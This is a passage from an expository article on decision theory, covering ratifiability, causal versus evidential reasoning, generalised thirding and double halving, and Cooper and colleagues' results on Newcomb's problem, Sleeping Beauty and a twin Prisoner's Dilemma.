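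Tewolde and colleagues also compare how hard the two kinds of policy are to find. Finding the best policy is NP-hard, even in problems with a single observation and at most three moves in a row, and under a standard assumption no fast method can reliably get close to the best value either. Finding a ratifiable policy is probably easier. An agent can start with any policy and repeatedly adjust its probabilities in whichever direction raises the ex ante value, until no small adjustment helps, though this may take very long. Computing a ratifiable policy to a given precision is at least as hard as any problem in CLS, a class that contains many hill-climbing problems like this one and for which nobody knows a generally fast method. If the expected number of times an observation occurs, whenever it isn't zero, has a known positive minimum, the problem also belongs to CLS and so is very unlikely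 to be NP-hard.

An agent with limited time might therefore settle for a ratifiable policy. But she has no quick way in general to tell whether a better one exists, because deciding whether any ratifiable policy reaches a given value is also NP-hard.

### One-boxing in a possible simulation

In Newcomb's problem there is only one ratifiable policy to find. Suppose that the predictor runs a single exact simulation of the agent and fills the opaque box if the simulation one-boxes. The simulated agent and the real one each choose once, so under thirding she is 50% confident that she is in the simulation. If she is, one-boxing causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the box. If she isn't, it costs her $1,000. As Cooper and colleagues calculate, the causal expected utility of one-boxing is higher by

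0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500

To model the 75% predictor, they have him toss a coin. On heads he fills the box at random, and on tails he simulates her and fills the box if the simulation one-boxes. If she is sure to one-box, the box is full with probability 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75, as it should be. This has the structure of Sleeping Beauty, with one choice after heads and two after tails. Thirding gives a credence of 1/3 to each of the three positions, only one of which is in a simulation, so one-boxing gains

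1/3 × $1,000,000 − 2/3 × $1,000 ≈ $332,667

The theorem gives the same figure. In advance, this agent's policy was worth $251,000 + $499,000 × *p*, where *p* is the probability of one-boxing. Dividing the slope, $499,000, by the expected number of choices, 1.5, gives about $332,667. Because the slope is the same at every *p*, one-boxing is better whatever policy she assumes she follows, and it is now the only ratifiable policy.

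A halfer who followed CDT would also one-box here. She would give a 1/4 probability to being simulated, which makes one-boxing better by $249,250. With a smaller prize, the two rules can disagree. If the opaque box held $2,500 when full, one-boxing would still be the better policy in advance, by $250. The thirder would calculate that one-boxing is better by about $167 and take one box, but the halfer would calculate that it is worse by $125 and take both.

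These calculations assume that in both positions the agent wants money for the real agent. In the twin Prisoner's Dilemma with exact copies, each twin normally cares about her own payoff, so defecting remains the only ratifiable act and the theorem doesn't apply. Suppose instead that the agent can't tell whether she is Anna or Anna's twin, and that in either position she wants only what is best for Anna. Cooperating lowers Anna's payoff by 1 if the agent is Anna and raises it by 2 if the agent is the twin. At equal credence, cooperating is better by 0.5 on average, so it is ratifiable.

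They also assume that the agent thinks she might be in a simulation, which depends on how the predictor works. If he predicts her choice without simulating her, there are no copies for thirding to count, and extending the theorem to such predictors requires further steps.

### Why EDT needs a different rule

An agent who follows EDT should not adopt thirding, because she already takes her other choices into account without it. *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem* discusses a bet that Beauty is offered each time she wakes. The bet costs $40 and pays $100 if the coin landed heads. If it landed tails, an evidential Beauty expects to lose $80, because accepting now is evidence that she also accepts on the other day. A causal Beauty counts only the $40 she loses today.

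A policy of accepting at price *c* gains 100 − *c* after heads and loses 2*c* after tails, so it is worthwhile in advance if *c* is below $33.33. The highest price Beauty will pay when she wakes depends on her decision theory and her credences.

| | Thirding | Halving |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | $33.33 | $50.00 |
| EDT | $20.00 | $33.33 |

A causal thirder accounts for the second awakening by giving tails twice the credence of heads, and an evidential halfer does so by counting the loss twice. Someone who combines EDT with thirding makes both adjustments, so she turns down a bet at $30 that would earn her $5 on average. Someone who combines CDT with halving makes neither, so she accepts the bet at $40, although that policy loses $10 on average. Piccione and Rubinstein described a similar problem for a causal halfer, who would accept a bet that gained $1.10 on one branch and lost $1 on each of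 two occasions on the other.

EDT with thirding also fails to choose the best policy for the absent-minded driver. It compares policies by their value at an exit, which is 2V(*p*)/(1 + *p*) for a policy of continuing with probability *p*. This value is highest at *p* ≈ 0.53, where the policy seems to be worth 1.67 at an exit but is worth only 1.28 in advance.

The rule that suits EDT is *generalised double halving*. The agent gives each complete course of events its ordinary probability, divided by the probability that she makes her present observation at least once. The number of times she makes it has no effect. In the original problem, this keeps Beauty's credence in heads at 1/2 even if she learns that it is Monday, hence "double". Piccione and Rubinstein had called the rule "Z-consistency" and thought it as reasonable as the other rule.

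A comment on Taylor's post shows why the combination works. What the agent does on making an observation cannot affect whether she makes it at least once, so the probability in the denominator is the same for every act she considers. Her act also doesn't affect courses of events that never include the observation. If she supposes that she acts the same way every time she makes the observation, her options therefore rank exactly as they do ex ante, and she has no reason to depart from the best policy. With a single possible observation, as in Three Awakenings, she will accept only the best policy, whereas a causal thirder can be content with the worst.

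She can still settle on a policy that isn't the best if there are two observations. In Tewolde and colleagues' example, she would reject the worthless policy of choosing C, because she can consider switching to an even mixture of L and R on every occasion at once. But she would accept R followed by Y, which is worth 1. To reach the 1.25, she would have to change her choices at both observations together, but she holds one fixed while considering the other. Tewolde and colleagues confirm that, in general, every best policy is acceptable to an evidential double halfer, and every policy acceptable to her is acceptable to a causal thirder, but neither statement holds in reverse.

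The evidential result also depends on treating choices made after different observations as independent. An agent who sees a red light might reasonably take her choice as evidence of what she would do on seeing a green one, if the two situations were otherwise alike. *A Dutch book against sleeping beauties who are evidential decision theorists* (Conitzer, 2015) constructs a variant of Sleeping Beauty with this kind of symmetry, in which evidential decision theorists accept a losing set of bets whether they are halfers or thirders.

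## Is the best policy ratifiable under other kinds of dependence?

Generalised thirding makes one-boxing ratifiable if the predictor runs an exact copy of the agent. But the predictor might instead rely on her past choices or a scan of her brain, and a twin might reason much as she does without being an exact copy. Cooper and colleagues ask whether a CDT agent could hold beliefs about her own position that make the best policy ratifiable in these cases too.

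They suggest one reason to hold such beliefs. Perhaps the agent should decide which things she might be by looking only at how they behave. A perfect forecast of her choice always matches what she does, just as an exact copy would, so she could allow that she is the forecast even if the predictor never simulated her. It is less clear what she should believe when the match is imperfect, and most of the paper deals with that problem.

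In their model, the agent picks a policy, and *dependants* then follow policies of their own. A dependant is any part of the world whose behaviour she takes to vary with her policy, such as a predictor, a twin, or the agent who carries out the choice. A dependence function F maps her policy to each dependant's policy, so F(p) = p for an exact copy. At each position a dependant draws an act from its policy, independently of earlier draws. The act helps determine which position comes next, and the sequence ends with a payoff for the agent.

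The model leaves out what the agent sees at each position. Suppose the players in a twin Prisoner's Dilemma wear shoes of different colours. An agent who looked down would know which twin she was, and under thirding she would then give no credence to being the other one. But the twins' choices might still be just as closely linked. Cooper and colleagues want beliefs that can reflect this link.

### A twin who decides twice

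Their main example is a harder version of the twins' dilemma. The police have caught Dorothea and her identical twin Theodora robbing a bank, and each must cooperate by staying silent or defect by testifying. Theodora takes a drug that prevents new memories, and the police wake her twice to ask for her decision. She counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Dorothea's payoffs are as follows.

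| | Theodora cooperates twice | Theodora defects at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Dorothea cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Dorothea defects | 5 | 2 |

Defecting gains Dorothea 2 whatever Theodora does, so under the ordinary test it is her only ratifiable policy.

In version (i) of the example, Theodora is the more indecisive twin. If Dorothea cooperates with probability *p*, she expects Theodora to cooperate on each awakening with probability

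F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³

This rises from 1/6 when Dorothea is sure to defect to 5/6 when she is sure to cooperate. Dorothea gets 2 if she defects, plus 3 if Theodora cooperates twice, so her policy is worth

V(p) = 2(1 − p) + 3F(p)²

Always defecting and always cooperating are each worth 2.08. The best policy is to cooperate with probability about 0.88, which is worth 2.19. Cooperating with a higher probability would lose Dorothea more than it gained her, because F is almost flat near *p* = 1.

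### Exact simulation models

Dorothea can explain this dependence by imagining that Theodora runs three simulations of her on each awakening. Theodora then copies the majority with probability 5/6 and does the opposite with probability 1/6. At least two of three independent simulations cooperate with probability 3p² − 2p³, and

1/6 + (5/6 − 1/6) × (3p² − 2p³) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³

which is exactly F(p). All the dependence in this imagined problem comes from exact copies, so generalised thirding applies. There are six simulations and one real Dorothea, so she is 6/7 confident that she is in a simulation.

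If she is, her choice matters only when the other two simulations disagree, which happens with probability 2p(1 − p). Cooperating then raises the probability that Theodora cooperates on that awakening by 2/3. This is worth 3 to Dorothea, provided that Theodora also cooperates on the other awakening. If she is the real Dorothea, cooperating costs her 2. On average, cooperating is therefore better than defecting by

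6/7 × 4p(1 − p)F(p) − 1/7 × 2

The result is one-seventh of the slope of V.

| Probability of cooperating | Value in advance | Average gain from cooperating | Ratifiable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.08 | −0.29 | yes |
| 0.36 | 1.68 | 0 | yes |
| 0.5 | 1.75 | 0.14 | no |
| 0.88 | 2.19 | 0 | yes |
| 1 | 2.08 | −0.29 | no |

The best policy now passes the test, but so does the worst one, at about 0.36. Always defecting still passes. As with exact copies, the test detects only whether a small change would help.

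The best policy would be excluded here if the imagined predictor read Dorothea's policy directly instead of sampling her acts, and Cooper and colleagues show with another example that this shortcut can have that effect. The shortcut treats a single choice as though it changed her whole policy. If she found herself in Theodora's position and chose to cooperate, Theodora would cooperate with probability F(1) = 5/6, and if she chose to defect, with probability F(0) = 1/6. Dorothea would be 2/3 confident that she was at one of Theodora's awakenings, and at *p* = 0.88 cooperating would look better by about 0.41, so she would want to cooperate for certain.

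Sampling can reproduce only some dependence functions. Cooper and colleagues prove that a simulation model exists exactly when every probability in F is a polynomial that one can write with no negative coefficients, using the probabilities of the acts as variables. Theodora's formula contains a minus sign, but one can rewrite it as

F(p) = (5/6)p³ + (5/2)p²(1 − p) + (1/2)p(1 − p)² + (1/6)(1 − p)³

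Each term covers one possible result of the three simulations, from three cooperations down to none. Its coefficient is the number of ways to get that result, multiplied by the probability that Theodora responds to it by cooperating. Neither number can be negative, so every simulation model has this form. Conversely, we can find a suitable response from the coefficients of any such polynomial.

Any polynomial that is positive for every policy can be put into this form, though it may require many simulations, but F(p) = 4p(1 − p) can't. A predictor with this dependence function never fills the box if the agent is sure to defect, so he must leave it empty when all his simulations defect. But he must also always fill it if she mixes evenly, and in that case his simulations will sometimes all defect.

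### Approximate models

In version (ii), Dorothea takes a drug of her own, which has a 0.2 probability of making her choose at random. If she would cooperate with probability *p* when unaffected, she actually cooperates with probability 0.8p + 0.1. She expects Theodora to cooperate on *both* awakenings with this same probability, so on each awakening Theodora cooperates with probability

F(p) = √(0.8p + 0.1)

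The policy is worth 2.1 + 0.8p, which is highest when Dorothea is sure to cooperate. Because of the square root, F is not a polynomial, so no simulation model reproduces it exactly.

Dorothea can still approximate it. Suppose Theodora runs *N* simulations on each awakening and applies the formula to the fraction that cooperate. If three out of four cooperate, for instance, she cooperates with probability √0.7, or about 0.84. As *N* grows, the fraction gets closer to *p* and the model to the true dependence. Cooper and colleagues prove that this works for any continuous dependence function, and that the best policies in the approximate problems approach the best policies in the original one. The best policies in the approximate problems are all ratifiable under thirding.

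With *N* simulations on each awakening, and one more to represent the drugged Dorothea, there are 2N + 1 positions. A single simulation that cooperates raises the probability of Theodora's cooperating twice by about 0.4/N. For the drugged Dorothea, deciding to cooperate costs 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. For large *N*, the average gain from cooperating is therefore about

(2N × 3 × 0.4/N − 1.6) / (2N + 1) = 0.8 / (2N + 1)

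This is positive, so cooperating for certain is the only ratifiable policy once *N* is large enough. But as *N* grows, Dorothea becomes almost certain that she is a simulation, and her choice makes almost no difference. The process does not end in settled beliefs that she could adopt in the original problem.

Being a limit of ratifiable policies is also only a weak reason to favor a policy. Approximations with ripples still approach the true function if the ripples get shallower at each stage, even if they also become more frequent. Each ripple can create a level spot in the value of the policy, and level spots are ratifiable. In a simple problem with one choice, Cooper and colleagues show that every policy is the limit of ratifiable policies for some sequence of rippled models. The case for a best policy is stronger, because every sequence of increasingly accurate models has ratifiable policies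 that approach the set of best policies.

### Models that fit only one policy

The ratifiability test concerns small departures from the policy the agent expects to follow. A model could therefore omit what would happen under very different policies. Cooper and colleagues call this local approximation.

Suppose Dorothea expects to cooperate for certain. She can imagine that Theodora runs one simulation on each awakening, and cooperates with probability 0.949 if the simulation cooperates and 0.527 if it defects. At *p* = 0.99, this model and the true function both give Theodora a 0.9445 probability of cooperating. At *p* = 0, the model gives 0.527 and the true function gives 0.316, but the test never uses this comparison.

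There are three positions, counting the simulation for the drugged Dorothea. Dorothea is 2/3 confident that she is in one of Theodora's simulations, where cooperating gains 3 × 0.4 = 1.2, and 1/3 confident that she is in her own, where cooperating loses 1.6. The average gain is 0.27, so cooperating for certain is ratifiable. Such a model exists at a given policy exactly when the dependence function is differentiable there, meaning that it has a well-defined slope in every direction.

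Dorothea's beliefs about the simulations now depend on what she expects to do. If she expected to defect, a model with one simulation per awakening would not work, because Theodora would need to cooperate with a probability of about 1.58 after a cooperating simulation. Dorothea would have to believe in at least two. Her policy is therefore evidence about how many simulations Theodora runs, although it does not cause Theodora to run them.

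### Generalised generalised thirding

Cooper and colleagues then drop the simulations altogether. In *generalised generalised thirding*, each dependant has a weight ρ and a transformation τ. The transformation says how the dependant behaves if the agent is in its position and chooses an act *a*. If the agent moves her policy a small fraction ε of the way towards doing *a* for certain, the dependant's policy must change from F(p) to approximately

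F(p) + ε × ρ × [τ(a) − F(p)]

As the agent's policy p moves towards an act *a*, F(p) moves towards τ(a) at ρ times the rate. With two acts, the slope of F must therefore equal ρ times the difference between the two transformed acts. The average of the transformed acts, weighted by the agent's policy, must also equal F(p).

The agent's credence that she is at position *s* is

P(s) = ρ(s) × N(s) / Σ ρ(s′) × N(s′)

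where N(s) is the expected number of times that the position comes up and ρ(s) is the weight of the dependant there. An exact copy can have a weight of 1 and a transformation that leaves acts unchanged, so with exact copies the rule includes ordinary thirding.

For the 75% predictor, F(p) = 0.25 + 0.5p is the probability that he fills the opaque box. Suppose the agent gives a weight of 1 to herself and 1 to the predictor. She is then 50% confident that she is the predictor's forecast. In that position, one-boxing fills the box with probability 0.75 and two-boxing with probability 0.25. One-boxing is therefore better by an average of

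0.5 × (0.5 × $1,000,000) − 0.5 × $1,000 = $249,500

Multiplying this by the total weight of 2 gives $499,000, the difference in ex ante value between one-boxing and two-boxing. In the earlier simulation model of this predictor, the average number of choices is 1.5, and $332,667 × 1.5 is also $499,000.

In version (ii) of the twins' dilemma, Dorothea can give herself a weight of 1 and Theodora a weight of 2. Theodora decides twice, so Dorothea is 4/5 confident that she is in Theodora's position. Cooperating gains 0.6 there and costs 1.6 in her own, for an average gain of 0.16. Multiplied by the total weight of 5, this is 0.8, the slope of V. (Cooper and colleagues instead give the drugged Dorothea a weight of 0.8 and leave her act unchanged, which gives a gain of 1/6. That choice fits their own definition only at *p* = 0.5, but it does not affect the verdict.)

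### Why the best policy is ratifiable

These calculations come out right because of the paper's main theorem: when the dependence functions are differentiable, a policy is ratifiable under generalised generalised thirding if and only if no small move towards any act would raise its ex ante value.

The proof extends the one for exact copies. If the agent moves her policy a fraction ε of the way towards act *a*, each dependant moves a fraction of about ερ towards τ(a). We can treat this as a chance of ερ, at each position, that the dependant follows τ(a) instead of its usual policy. The effect on ex ante value is the sum, over all positions, of this chance times N(s) times the resulting gain or loss. As before, cases with two or more such changes are too rare to affect the slope.

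Now let W be the sum of ρ(s) × N(s) over all positions. Dividing by W turns the weights into the agent's credences, so

slope of the ex ante value towards *a* = W × [U(a) − U(policy)]

where U is causal expected utility under her new beliefs. Unless W is zero, the slope is positive exactly when *a* is causally better than her policy, and it follows, as with exact copies, that an ex ante optimal policy must be ratifiable. If W is zero, small changes of policy affect nothing, every act looks equally good, and the policy passes trivially.

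The theorem also covers problems with several observations. The agent applies the rule to one observation at a time and holds fixed what she would do after the others. In counterfactual mugging, for example, suppose the predictor foresees the probability that she would pay, but does so without simulating her. With weights of 1, an agent who sees tails still has credence 1/2 that she is the forecast he uses after heads. Paying is then better by $4,950 on average, as it was when he ran a copy of her. A causalist can therefore pay, but she has to doubt that the coin she sees shows how the toss landed.

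### Predictors who notice every trace

The results so far require the dependence function to be at least continuous. Cooper and colleagues use a story about poisoned wine to show that, without this assumption, no reasonable beliefs make the best policy ratifiable in every case. A demon gives the agent a bottle of wine, which he poisoned the day before if he foresaw any positive probability that she would drink it. Drinking good wine is worth 1 to her, drinking poisoned wine −100, and not drinking 0. The best policy is never to drink, because under any other policy the wine is certain to be poisoned.

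Suppose she expects to follow this policy. If she is the demon's forecast, nothing she does matters, since the real agent will not drink. If she is the real agent, the wine is safe and she would enjoy it. So she prefers to drink, and the best policy is not ratifiable.

The argument relies on two conditions. Beliefs are *faithful* if they give some credence to being every exact copy that has a positive probability of existing, and treat each copy as more likely to do an act if the agent chooses it. Beliefs are *fanciful* if they give credence to positions that could not come up under the agent's policy. In the wine case, beliefs that are faithful and not fanciful always make drinking look better. To avoid this, an agent who knew that she would never drink would still have to give a probability of at least 1/101 to the wine being poisoned, given that she was the real agent.

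As with Halpern's predictor, who reacted to any randomising, the problem disappears if the demon has to rely on samples. If he runs one simulation and poisons the wine when the simulation drinks, a policy of drinking with probability *p* is worth p − 101p². The best probability is then 1/202. With a hundred simulations, any one of which can trigger the poison, it is about 0.005%. Both policies are ratifiable under thirding. A causalist is unable to ratify the best policy only when the demon detects any willingness to drink, however slight.

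Allowing the agent fanciful beliefs does not make the best policy ratifiable in general. Cooper and colleagues describe problems in which the agent's odds affect the world only after rounding. Suppose a device rounds her probability of choosing option 1 down to the nearest tenth and makes two separate choices using the rounded probability. She gets 0 if neither choice is option 1, 1 if exactly one is, and some amount *u* if both are. An even mixture is among the best policies for every *u* between about −0.22 and 0.18. For it to be ratifiable, she must expect option 1 to be exactly as good as its alternative for every *u* in this range. If her beliefs cannot vary with the payoffs, this is possible only if she thinks that her choice has no effect at all. The same holds at every other mixture, so a theory that ratifies the best policy in all these problems must ratify every mixture, including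 very bad ones.

### Random draws that match

The theorem also assumes that dependants make their random draws independently. The offer of two boxes for $1 each shows why it needs this assumption. In that offer, the predictor puts $3 in the box that his simulation does not take. When the simulation's draws always match the agent's, declining is the best policy, but the ordinary test rejects it.

Allowing that she might be the simulation does not help. If she expects both copies to decline, the simulation's choice makes no difference, because the real agent will leave the money where it is. But the real agent could take a box for $1 and expect to find $1.50 inside. So any credence that she is the real agent, however small, makes taking a box look better than declining.

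CDT never recommends declining, whatever the agent expects to do, provided that she does not treat her own existence as evidence about the other copy's choice. Cooper and colleagues allow her any expectations, whereas ratifiability requires her to be certain of her policy, which might be too demanding here. Suppose she thinks she is at least as likely to take box 1 as box 2. If she is the real agent, box 2 has an expected profit of at least $0.50. If she is the simulation, taking box 2 is at least as good as declining, because it puts the $3 in the box that she is more likely to take.

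### Are the beliefs reverse-engineered?

Even where the theorem applies, a causalist may ask why she should hold the beliefs it requires. Cooper and colleagues say openly that they aim to find reasonable beliefs that justify the best policies. She may worry that they started with the verdict and worked backwards to the beliefs that generalised generalised thirding assigns.

The charge is partly unfair, because the beliefs are constrained. They may depend on the positions, the policy and the dependence functions, but not on the payoffs. For example, an agent can't increase her credence that she is the forecast just because the opaque box holds a larger prize. The same beliefs must therefore support the best policy whatever the prizes are, and the wine and rounding cases show that this is sometimes impossible.

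Within those constraints, the agent can still use any weight large enough to keep the transformed acts within the range of possible probabilities. The following table shows some of her options with the 75% predictor, assuming she one-boxes for certain and gives herself a weight of 1.

| Weight on predictor | Credence that she is the forecast | What one-boxing gains there | Average gain | Gain × total weight |
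|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 40% | $750,000 | $299,400 | $499,000 |
| 1 | 50% | $500,000 | $249,500 | $499,000 |
| 2 | 67% | $250,000 | $166,333 | $499,000 |
| 99 | 99% | $5,051 | $4,990 | $499,000 |

The more confident she is that she is the forecast, the less influence she must think her choice has there. She can raise the weight on herself in the same way, and then her credence that she is the forecast can take any value strictly between 0 and 1, however low. But then her decision to two-box only sometimes results in two-boxing, even when she is the real agent.

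That is odd if these numbers are supposed to describe where she thinks she is. Sleeping Beauty, choosing between 1/2 and 1/3, at least has arguments about evidence on each side. No evidence could settle whether this agent should be 40% or 99% confident that she is a forecast. Her bets couldn't reveal her confidence either, because a bet on her position is another set of payoffs, and the theorem gives the same ratifiable policies whichever weights she uses. Only the combination of credence and influence matters, and it adds up to the slope of the ex ante value. That slope already includes the evidential dependence that she is supposed to ignore under CDT.

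In any problem with a simulation model, the agent can use the number of simulations as the weight, which might make the weights seem less arbitrary. But not every weight can be interpreted this way. Cooper and colleagues construct a dependence function for which a weight of 2 is enough at *p* = 1/2, although no model with an average of two simulations or fewer fits it. At that weight, the agent's act in each position would have to fully determine the dependant's act. Two independent simulations can't both do this, because they may disagree.

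Conitzer used Three Awakenings to argue that a good result does not show that the beliefs behind it are correct. A good result might come from two errors that cancel out. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* discusses people who reject either EDT or a theory of self-locating belief because the two together can lead an agent into a series of losing bets. Such losses might count against either part of the combination.

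The beliefs need support from somewhere else, and how much they have depends on the mechanism. If the predictor simulates the agent, she has ordinary grounds for thinking she might be the simulation, which would want what she wants. It is harder to say why Dorothea, if she thought she might be Theodora, should still care only about Dorothea's sentence. The calculation requires this because it uses Dorothea's payoffs at every position.

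The theorem holds even when a dependant has no mind. In Joyce's Murder Lesion, the lesion has a probability of 0.75 if the agent shoots and 0.125 if she refrains. If Halpern's blending condition holds, only shooting with probability 0.6 passes the ordinary test, and that policy is worth 0. The ex ante optimal policy is to shoot with probability 0.3, which is worth 1.125. To ratify it with weights of 1, the agent must be 50% confident that she is the lesion. The expected g
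ain and loss from shooting then balance: she gains 3.75 if she is herself and loses 3.75 if she is the lesion, because "shooting" then makes the lesion more likely to be present.

A causalist could identify only with dependants that work through something like her own reasoning, and not with lesions. The suggestion that she might be anything that behaves as she does gives her some basis for this restriction, although the suggestion was meant for exact matches. But the theorem would then no longer cover every differentiable dependence, and she would still take both boxes against a predictor who had only read her genes.
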